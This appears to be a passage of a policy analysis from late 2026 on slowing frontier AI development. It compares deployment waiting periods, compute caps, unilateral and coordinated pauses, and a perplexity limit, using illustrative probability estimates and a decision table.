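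Even these estimates are generous, because Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could try to avoid it by making many small upgrades. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) drafts a tighter rule. Before using any version of a covered model for more than safety testing, the developer would file a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor and then wait. The wait would be 10 days at first and perhaps 90 eventually. Each new version would be compared with the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small upgrades would soon trigger the rule.

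Other rules slow research more directly. A cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable would take effect immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, so elifland and romeo (2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*) would ideally use both. Some companies would prefer to block a model only if they can't show that it is safe. Westover (2026, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*) compares this to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

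The main advantage of a law is that it slows all the American companies together, which leaves their order unchanged. If Anthropic waits alone, it loses ground to OpenAI and Google, and in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects it to have less than a month of lead to give up.

It would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A delay of about four months fits within that lead, but a delay of one or two years does not, and this is the main point on which he and Lifland disagree. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he mentions international agreement only briefly. Lifland thinks the necessary slowdown is longer than America's lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed, he would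 resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls. These might widen the lead and allow a longer delay.

### Does it matter who abstains?

All these proposals face the objection that if one developer holds back, another will build the same thing. The political scientist Allan Dafoe described the general mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). People can decline to use a technology, but where states and companies compete hard, those that decline a powerful technology lose wealth and security to those that adopt it. Over time the adopters dominate, whatever anyone wanted. In the powder-keg model, competition is a standing condition, and each company's next training run is only a spark.

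Dafoe's mechanism is strongest over long periods. It gives good reason to think somebody will eventually build very capable AI, but much less reason to think this will happen by 2028, or before anyone knows how to control it. A delay can still prevent a disaster if safety research catches up in the meantime.

Past cases of restraint offer mixed evidence. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. They were few, they knew one another, and nobody expected to win a war by going first. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Both cases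 suggest that restraint is easier when those who hold back lose little, and a company that falls behind in AI could lose a great deal.

It might lose less than it fears if Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If hospitals, banks and armies take years to reorganise around a new model, building it a few months earlier confers less power. Their argument is less reassuring about automated AI research than about the wider economy, because a company can adopt automated research without waiting for anyone outside to change.

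The writer Scott Alexander used a version of the competition argument in a November 2026 essay against "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He favours a global pause. Failing that, he wants to leave open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, work on its safety while their lead lasts, and release it just before reckless rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replies that this plan amounts to open nationalism, since both sides conclude that the good people must go faster. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

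A commenter under StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the case for continuing. Suppose AI development has a 0.80 probability of going well if the most careful company leads and 0.60 if a rival does. If that company stops alone, it lowers the probability of a good outcome, provided that stopping doesn't change what the rivals do.

That condition is the crux. Let q be the chance that the others slow down too, and suppose that the probability of success is then 0.95. Stopping for good gives

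0.95q + 0.60(1 − q),

which is better than 0.80 only if q is above 0.57.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that critics attack the weakest form of a pause. In his version, a company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. If the company loses a little ground by pausing and then resuming, and its probability of success falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the pause is worth trying when q is above 0.12. The numbers are invented, but this threshold is far below the earlier 0.57, and much of the disagreement about "stopping" arises because people have different actions in mind. Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to a plain one. He thinks companies seldom commit to acting on ambiguous evidence, as a conditional pause would require.

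### Four decisions open in December 2026

An analyst can now fill in a record for each of several decisions. The decisions need a common outcome that someone could check. One possible outcome is that by 31 December 2027 at least one company has a superhuman AI researcher, and no independent evaluator working inside the company has publicly judged that the company can control the system. This falls well short of a catastrophe, but a catastrophe could easily begin from it.

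One of the four decisions concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but see two weaknesses. Companies could game the measure, and they could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. This "overhang" of unused progress would let them catch up quickly once the limit ended.

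All the probabilities and closing dates in the table are illustrative.

| | Longer delay | Binding wait | Perplexity limit | US–China deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Congress and the president | Leading American developers | The two governments |
| Action | Put off pretraining for six more weeks | Require a wait of 60 to 90 days | Agree on a limit and an outside judge | Ban fully automated AI research, with verification |
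| Evidence that the option is live | Strong: Anthropic has just done it once | Moderate: Amodei backs it, and control of Congress is about to change | Moderate: OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it, but named no judge | Weak: the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Other routes to the outcome | A rival gets there first | Foreign developers, or many small upgrades | Post-training of existing models | A secret project |
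| Probability on the present course | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability with the action | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the actor takes it | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected closing date | 31 January 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 30 September 2027 |
| Sign that it has closed | Pretraining begins | A company fully automates its research | A leading developer trains past the proposed limit | Either government rules out talks |

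The table's estimates rest partly on the modelled delays. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving is about 6% a month in late 2027, a wait in force from January would cut the probability by about 12 points, because it postpones that milestone by two months. A law passed in June would be too late to achieve the full postponement, so the table's estimate is six points. The longer delay postpones the milestone by two or three days, which accounts for half a point, and the rest of its estimate is an allowance for extra safety work.

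Where an adviser should spend effort depends on how far the effort could raise the actor's chance of acting, not on how high that chance already is. Raising the chance of a binding wait from 0.15 to 0.25 would lower the overall risk by 0.10 × 0.06, or 0.006. Raising the chance of a deal with China from 0.02 to 0.04 would also lower it by 0.006 (0.02 × 0.30), even though the deal is much less likely than the binding wait and the increase in its chance is smaller.

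The decisions also affect one another. Another delay by Anthropic would gain only days in the model, but it might be worth more than the table shows if it made other companies more willing to accept a common limit. A weak federal law could be worth less if it stopped states from passing stronger ones. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Anthropic's decision is the first entry anyone can check. If pretraining begins in January, the analyst should mark the option of a longer delay as closed, although Anthropic could still halt the run at a higher cost. If pretraining begins before the promised security is finished, the analyst should also lower the estimate of how much the first six weeks achieved.
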